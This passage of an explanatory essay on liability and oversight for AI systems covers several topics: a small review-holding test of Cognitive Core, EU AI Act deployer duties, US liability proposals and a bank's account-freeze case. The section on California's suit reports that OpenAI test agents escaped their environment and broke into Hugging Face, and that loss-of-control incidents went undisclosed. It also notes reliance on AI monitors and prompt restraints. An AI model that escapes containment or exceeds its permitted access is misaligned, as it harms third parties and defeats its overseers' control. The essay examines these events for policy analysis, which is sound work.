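| System | Correct | Wrong, held for a person | Wrong, with no review |
|---|---|---|---|
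| Cognitive Core | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| ReAct | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 4 | 0 | 7 |

Seck emphasises the last column, since an insurer can still correct an error that waits for a person. But Cognitive Core held seven of the 11 cases for review, including five that it had decided correctly. A system that held seven cases at random would have had a 38% chance of including both errors. The simpler methods had no means of holding a case, so all their errors were bound to go through. Seck also picked cases that would expose the weaknesses Cognitive Core was designed to fix. No human reviewers took part, so the test does not show whether a person would have corrected the two errors. The test is useful as a demonstration of how to keep a record, but it provides only weak evidence that the system can detect its own errors.

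### What the EU AI Act requires of deployers

Article 14 covers how providers design high-risk systems for oversight, and Article 26 covers the organisations that use them, called deployers. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed poses a risk to people's health, safety or rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

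This partly answers Elish, because an organisation that assigns oversight to an untrained person is itself breaking the law and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 26 fits supervision best, since it assumes someone is overseeing the system while it runs. A deployer could also meet it with approval gates, but would struggle to do so with preset limits or an automated reviewer alone.

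Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short, because the plumber might learn only a year later, when a lender refuses a mortgage, that the freeze is still on file. Banks generally have to keep their logs under financial-services law instead.

The July 2026 amendments postponed Article 26, along with Article 14, until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, Article 26 probably would not help the plumber, because the list of high-risk uses excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The GDPR is more useful, because a three-day freeze that stops someone paying the rent could well count as a significant automated decision. The plumber could then demand an explanation and, unless a law specifically authorises automated fraud checks, a human review.

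### California's suit against OpenAI

The most prominent test of a developer's responsibility is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco on November 16. The state alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in an environment they could escape. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

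Nobody at OpenAI approved the attack, and California does not argue that anyone did. Its case rests on earlier decisions about safeguards and monitoring, much like a case against the head of fraud over the threshold. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," Bonta said, as Wells reported in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (2026). Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

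The suit also shows why records matter. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but it had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that California accuses the company of withholding details of the rest. OpenAI says it has since isolated its tests better and added monitoring. It objects that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI", according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026).

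The state is suing for unfair business practices and public nuisance. It wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the orders to stop the practices could matter much more to OpenAI. No ruling had been reported by early December.

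A win for California would support combining enforced limits with supervision, since the state faults both OpenAI's containment and its monitoring. It could also be an argument against relying on automated reviewers alone. Johnson notes that METR and others testified to Congress that many leading developers mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or restrain them through prompts. But the case would give little guidance on how a bank and its supplier should share responsibility, because OpenAI both built and ran the agents.

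In June 2026, Florida's attorney general filed a suit over ChatGPT's effects on users, including children, that also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. This is the reverse of a moral crumple zone, because the blame would fall on the person with the most authority.

### Proposals to make developers liable

On November 19, US Congress members Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would place more responsibility on developers (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would require safety frameworks and incident reports from developers of the most advanced models, with civil penalties for violations. The discussion draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest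 AI bills yet* (December 2026). The proposal had not become law as of December 4.

Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which Wu described in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026), would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would make developers liable for defective design and failure to warn. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a system, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. A bank that retrained the fraud model on its own customers' data might therefore count as a developer.

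The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model bill for US states that would treat the most advanced AI models as products and allow joint and several liability along the chain of companies behind them. An injured person could then collect the full amount from any liable company and leave the companies to divide the cost. A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider how adequate its control mechanisms were. A second bill, on strict liability, would remove the need for an injured person to prove carelessness and would void contracts that make others cover the developer's losses, according to the institute's summary (2026).

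Developers cannot supervise every approver, so liability would push them to build in safeguards such as enforced limits and automated reviewers. Developer liability could also make deployers less careful. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In the plumber's case, that was probably the bank, which could have shortened the 72-hour freeze or had someone phone the customer on Saturday. In the Hugging Face case, it was almost certainly the developer, OpenAI, because Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents.

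The federal draft fits Hugging Face's situation much better than the plumber's. A bank's fraud model is unlikely to be among the most advanced AI models, and its developer intended it to freeze accounts. Europe's revised product liability rules, which cover software sold after December 9, 2026, do not help the plumber either, because they exclude purely financial losses. That leaves an ordinary claim against the bank for €500 and a missed rent payment, and the result may depend on whether the bank can show why it froze the account.
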